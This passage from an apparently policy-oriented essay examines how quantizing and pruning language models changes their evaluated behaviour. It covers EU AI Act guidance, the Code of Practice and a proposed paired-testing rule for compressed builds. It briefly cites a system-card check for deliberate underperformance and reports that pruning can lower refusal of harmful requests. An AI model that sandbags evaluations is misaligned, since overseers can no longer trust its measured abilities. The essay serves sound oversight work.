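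Naming the method isn't enough either, because the calibration text and the serving software also affect the results. When Singh changed only the random sample of calibration text, the ranking of two 4-bit methods reversed in five of eight comparisons. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, against 57.2% for the original. Most of the loss disappeared in a spot check with other software, which suggested a bug in vLLM rather than a bad conversion.

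Developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, distinguish some versions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's card for that model on a check for deliberate underperformance, which used transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final one, and one trained only to be helpful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards. These labels identify a stage of training or a set of safeguards, but they don't show whether the tested weights had the same precision and sparsity as the deployed ones.

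### What EU guidance requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on providers of the most advanced models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, count anything the original provider does to a model after pre-training begins as part of the same model's life. The guidelines mention quantization and distillation, and the wording is broad enough to include pruning. A provider that converts its own model therefore doesn't create a new one, but if the model poses systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life.

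Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter calls for light, mostly automated evaluations at chosen points. If a deliberate change gives reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, the provider must complete a full reassessment before releasing the changed version. Such grounds include material changes in the model's capabilities or propensities. The Code's definition of "model" includes widely used versions, so the assessment covers a popular compressed build.

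The Code lets a provider skip some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, but this provision suits conversions badly. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks. A pruned model will usually meet that condition because it has lost ability, even if it also refuses fewer harmful requests. The Code also requires no other reasonable grounds to expect a material increase in risk. The evidence that conversion can weaken refusal seems to be such a ground, at least until someone has tested the converted model.

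If another company or a hobbyist converts the model, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. According to its *General FAQ*, most modifications fall below this threshold. Sparse conversions nearly always will, since one-shot pruning takes only hours and even retraining usually needs a small fraction of the original computing.

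The amount of computing a conversion uses is a poor measure of how much it changes behaviour. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider measuring behaviour directly and list pruning among the changes that affect it. They discuss comparing the original and modified models' answers to individual questions, but prefer to compare broad profiles of ability because they see generality as the defining feature of these models. An ability profile could miss that a converted model has become less likely to refuse requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of propensities, but leave it to later work. They don't set a threshold for counting a modified model as new, which they regard as a policy decision.

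Under the separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, a change counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) advises operators to work out in advance which changes would trigger new duties.

### A proportionate rule

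Repeating every evaluation for every build would take too much time and money. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most systemic risks, and a popular open model may have dozens of compressed versions, many of them made by people with no budget for testing. Some conversions also change very little. Copying a layer into identical experts can leave the output unchanged apart from rounding, and Kübler and colleagues detected no loss in several of the quantized models they tested.

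Testing only the most heavily compressed build isn't enough to show that milder ones are safer. LLaMA-2 Chat refused more often than the original with 20% of its attention weights removed and less often with 30% removed, so refusal doesn't rise or fall steadily as sparsity increases.

A better way to save effort is to treat abilities and dispositions separately. If the original network couldn't help with a dangerous task, a version with half its weights removed and no further training probably can't either, so the developer can usually reuse the results of the original's expensive ability tests. Refusal and fairness can get worse as ability falls, so the developer has to test them again. Recovery training on new data can teach the network new skills, which weakens the case for reusing the ability results.

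A proportionate rule could then require a short, automated, paired test of every build that changes the original's output, with margins set in advance. The test would cover all the behaviours described above, because behaviour can change a lot in rare situations even when the average change is small. If the results stay within the margins, the original's other evaluations would still apply to the build. If refusal of harmful requests falls by more than its margin, the developer would repeat the full safety evaluation before release, regardless of how much computing the conversion used. Small developers could comply by running a shared public test and publishing the results with the sparsity pattern, precision, number of experts per token and serving software.
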